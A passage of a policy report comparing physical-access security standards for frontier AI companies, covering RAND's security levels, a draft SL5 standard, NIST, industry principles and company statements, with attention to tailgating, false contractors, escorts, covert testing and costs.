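Guidance written for AI developers can be even less specific. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is a risk-based guide for developers and policymakers. One control in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* is to "limit entry to areas with sensitive data to authorized personnel only." This sets a goal but doesn't explain how a guard should recognize an impostor.

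### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 study of model weights has a security level for each of its five classes of attacker, from amateurs (SL1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (SL5). Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND lists these measures for entry and testing:

| Level | Entry measures added | Tests added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Weights mainly in cloud providers' data centers, which have guards | Internal security review at least once a year |
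| SL2 | Only authorized people in data centers; restricted and logged visits; guards, cameras and alarms at offices; company-run ID readers at secure areas | Outside penetration test of the system; drills for employees |
| SL3 | Two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints between public space and the machines; frequent sweeps for intruders; background checks on all employees | Penetration tests of physical access |
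| SL4 | Guards and digital systems on every route; paper and electronic records of every entry; no phones or laptops near the weights; no third parties | Physical tests of the place where the weights are kept |
| SL5 | Several armed guards; nobody works with the system alone; frequent inspections of equipment for tampering | No further physical tests |

At SL2, an impostor may need to convince only one guard, who may work for the building's owner. SL3 adds a second barrier on every path to the machines and requires the company or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, to run the data center's security. At SL4, even two people together cannot reach the weights without further approval, so deceiving one receptionist should not be enough.

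The sweeps at SL3 give staff another chance to find someone who has already got in. RAND suggests doing them hourly. An intruder who arrives at a random time and stays for 15 minutes has a 25 percent chance of being there when a sweep starts. Even then, the person doing the sweep has to recognize that the intruder doesn't belong, which is easier in a nearly empty data center at night than in a busy office.

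The benchmarks don't mention tailgating or require a door that admits one person at a time. Two ordinary card-controlled doors would count as two locked entrances, although a follower could pass through both behind the same employee. The benchmarks also don't require staff to confirm a contractor's visit with whoever ordered the work. SL4 avoids that problem by barring third parties from the place where the weights are kept. That rule is difficult to follow in a data center where equipment breaks down every day, unless the company employs all its own repair staff.

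RAND stresses that the benchmarks are not a standard and that a company may reach the same level of protection by other means. It doesn't appear to have published a separate standard for SL3. But others use the levels as requirements. The *Safety and Security Framework*, for example, calls for measures that meet "at least RAND SL3 security goals." If a company says it meets such a goal, an outsider still doesn't know what happens at its front desk.

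To protect research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add measures that affect offices more directly. At level 3, these include clear desks, screening of new hires and protection against surveillance through windows. At level 4, high-risk areas have biometric locks, the most sensitive ideas can be accessed only by two or more people together, and staff are checked when they leave a secure workspace.

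A company may choose different security levels for its weights and its ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for ideas. Such a company could have a heavily guarded data center and an ordinary reception desk at its research office, where an intruder is more likely to find something useful.

### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has much more specific rules for doors. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, published in March for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its acknowledged contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, but this doesn't mean that either company has adopted the draft.

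Under the draft, any system that can reach the protected models or secrets over a network must be inside a protected area called a "Red Zone." This applies to offices as well as data centers, so a San Francisco office connected to the protected network would need its own Red Zone. It would have to be enclosed on all sides and have no windows unless safety codes require them.

The catalogue's optional control on vestibules leaves the locations blank, and Thiergart and colleagues specify "All Red Zone entry and exit points." Each entrance must have interlocking doors, more than one authentication factor and sensors that detect a second person, which an ordinary card reader cannot do.

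The draft also fills in the control on unescorted access. It refers to five sensitivity levels for staff, and only people at the highest level may be in a Red Zone without an escort. At least two of them must be there at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one level below, must be continuously escorted by someone at the highest level, and the company must log all their activities.

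The draft admits outside technicians, whom RAND's benchmarks exclude from SL4 upwards. This is more practical for repairs, but it depends on the escort noticing when a technician does something wrong. The draft doesn't specify how the company should confirm that the technician is genuine, so an impostor with a believable work order could get in, though only under supervision.

Version 0.1 also doesn't require covert tests of the entrance. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction, and Thiergart and colleagues assume that companies will also follow existing high-security standards. The omission therefore doesn't show that the researchers consider covert tests unnecessary. A later version could add covert tests by adopting the catalogue's optional control on physical testing and choosing unannounced attempts.

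The draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify a Red Zone, whereas the government facilities for highly classified intelligence on which Red Zones are modeled need official accreditation. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance, and the draft leaves the question open. Outside testers could also help answer it by checking whether a certified entrance works, at least against the methods they try.

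### Documents that say little about doors

NIST's draft SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026) covers only the computing environment. The site perimeter, the building and the personnel are "beyond the scope of this document," and NIST plans to cover them in a related project. The draft's "access zone" is the part of the system that handles network connections, not an entrance. A company could follow every recommendation without considering who can walk into the building. Public comment closed on September 25, and NIST is still developing its framework for the whole data center.

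The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) covers physical security in very general terms. Its 12 principles include giving people only the access they need and using several layers of protection. Another is that "no entity, user, system or device is trusted by default." A guard who applied this to a technician in uniform would check the work order. But the principles don't mention tailgating, visitors, escorts or covert tests. The association describes them as a foundation for more detailed guidance to come.

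| Document | Following through doors | False contractors | Escorts | Covert tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's catalogue | Optional vestibules; training | Visitor records; training | Required when the organization decides | Optional |
| RAND's benchmarks | Not mentioned | No check on the visit; third parties barred from SL4 | Authorized staff supervise one another at SL5 | Physical tests from SL3, but not necessarily covert |
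| Thiergart and colleagues | Vestibules and sensors at every Red Zone entrance | No check on the visit; escort required | Continuous, by staff at the highest level | Not in version 0.1 |
| Guo and Tomlinson | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Security Industry Association | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The most important gap, shown in the third column, is that none of these documents contains a rule to confirm a contractor's visit with whoever supposedly ordered the work. This check would expose most false contractors, needs no construction and takes a few minutes per visit. It may be missing because standards for high-security buildings concentrate on barriers and clearances, or because their writers expect each site to put it in its guards' orders.

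Until there is a dedicated standard, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from a proven baseline and adding requirements for AI. Thiergart and colleagues do this with the NIST catalogue. The approach saves work, but whoever writes the additions has to notice which useful controls the baseline leaves optional.

### The EU code and company statements

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign this chapter agree to limit physical access to data centers and other sensitive workplaces, including offices, to people who need to be there, and to inspect these places regularly for unauthorized people and devices. Each company decides how to control its own doors. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety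 and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

The companies' own safety frameworks mostly describe which attackers they aim to stop. Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025 to stop most non-state attackers, but not states that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's framework that year recommended security levels based on RAND's, with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. xAI's framework aimed to stop a motivated non-state thief, and Meta's allowed only a small group of staff to access its riskiest models. These aims don't determine how well a reception desk must screen visitors.

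Anthropic's 2024 policy called for visitor logs. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun using fingerprint checks for some rooms. Visitor logs help investigators after an intrusion, and fingerprint checks can stop a stranger who arrives alone, but neither stops someone from following an employee through an ordinary door.

OpenAI and Google have described stronger measures for data centers. In 2024, OpenAI proposed that AI data centers have fortified buildings, constant monitoring, bans on bringing in devices that can store data, and rules requiring two people to be present. This was a proposal for the industry, so it doesn't establish what OpenAI does at its own sites. A 2020 Google video about its data centers described iris scans at the entrance and testers who try to break in.

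None of these statements reports how many times testers tried to get in and how many times they succeeded. Without those numbers, an outsider can't compare a company with the federal buildings and hospitals that GAO tested. A company could publish them as yearly totals, without revealing which entrance failed or how.

Outside estimates of the companies' security are informal. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters, put a fictional leading US company at SL2 in early 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who use their own scale, wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels. Both estimates cover security in general, and neither is based on covert tests at the companies' doors. If the SL2 estimate was right, a company could have had guards, cameras and logged visits and still depended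 on one guard to recognize a false story.

### What strict entry costs

The burden rises steeply with the level of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that levels 1 and 2 of their scale impose little burden, and that staff begin to notice the constraints at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are likely to change how the whole organization works. At level 4, for instance, employees may work remotely only from approved fixed locations and must follow strict rules on international travel. These rules restrict researchers more than locking up a few servers would, because researchers carry their ideas with them.

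Escorts make repairs more expensive. Suppose a data center has ten one-hour repair visits a day in a Red Zone, and each takes up two people at the highest sensitivity level. That adds up to 20 hours of staff time a day, or two and a half full-time jobs. Staff already working in the room could supply some of that time, but someone concentrating on their own repair makes a poor escort.

Hiring also slows down. If vetting a new researcher takes 60 working days and the researcher needs two hours a day in a Red Zone, a colleague has to provide 120 hours of escort. The draft allows provisional access with extra safeguards, which may reduce the escort hours. It does not settle how companies should screen people who are not US citizens, or how closely they can monitor staff in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private vetting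 can stop the most capable nation-states, and suggest that companies may need help from the government.

Construction sites need different methods. A vestibule that takes 20 seconds per person admits 180 people an hour, so a shift of 900 workers would take five hours to enter. A site can instead use a staffed gate and a daily list of workers from each contractor. The government rules on which the draft SL5 standard is based call for a security plan during construction. Involving security staff early can reduce costs, since it is cheaper to move a wall on a drawing than in a finished building. The Security Industry Association recommends bringing them in before the company buys land or signs a lease.

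RAND proposes very strict SL5 data centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It lists restricted physical access among the constraints that would keep them from general use.

The Security Industry Association calls for "Proportionate Security Friction," meaning that controls should cause only as much inconvenience as they need to reduce the risk, and that a company choosing between two measures that protect equally well and cost the same should pick the less disruptive one. This is sensible, but hard to apply without covert tests, because a company can easily measure how long a vestibule delays people but not how many intruders it deters.

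### Which route to close first

Many security experts would spend first on defending against remote attacks and insiders. RAND's 2024 study cites a collection of more than 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches, almost 12 percent of which involved some physical element. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about leaks through people. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords and weaknesses in widely used software.

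The breach figures only partly support this view. They cover only breaches that someone discovered and reported, and the definition of a physical element may be broad. They also cover organizations of all kinds, few of which hold anything as valuable to a foreign state as a frontier model's weights.

The main argument for spending on door security is that attackers turn to whichever route is weakest. RAND notes that if a company's premises are well secured, attackers may try its employees' devices at home or in public places. By the same logic, securing the network makes the front door more attractive to attackers. But securing the door may also send them elsewhere, so the argument supports balanced spending more than spending on doors.

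Suppose an attacker has a 60 percent chance of success over the network, 40 percent through an insider and 30 percent at the door. If the attacker picks the best route, improving security at the door doesn't lower the 60 percent chance of success. The door becomes the weakest point only after the company cuts both of the other chances below 30 percent.

A patient attacker may try all three. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent (1 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7). Cutting the chance of success at the door from 30 to 10 percent lowers this to 78 percent, while cutting the chance on the network from 60 to 40 percent lowers it to 75 percent. The network improvement reduces the overall risk more, but the door could still be the better investment if improving it costs less than about 57 percent as much.

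These calculations ignore how long each measure takes. A company can change its password rules in a week, but Thiergart and colleagues argue that it has to plan secure buildings years in advance. A company that always spends on the most urgent threat may need a secure building three years before it can have one. MATS, a research training program, reports that the team behind the SL5 standard is already prototyping mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier AI companies.

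This argument applies to walls, vestibules and the choice of site, but it is no reason to delay cheap measures such as calling hosts, checking work orders and testing whether guards do these things. Such measures would take little money from network security, so the dispute over priorities is mainly about construction, escorts and vetting.

Companies may also spend too little on security across all routes of attack. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property but that market forces alone won't solve the problem. A theft of weights could harm people who are neither customers nor shareholders, and the company has little commercial reason to pay to protect them.

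RAND outlines several ways to make security standards effective. The government could enforce them for high-risk developers, or require them of companies that want to supply federal agencies. An industry group could certify companies, or companies could regulate themselves while sharing information with the government. Under any of these arrangements, inspectors would need to run covert tests, as well as review documents and tour sites, to judge how guards treat someone posing as a technician.
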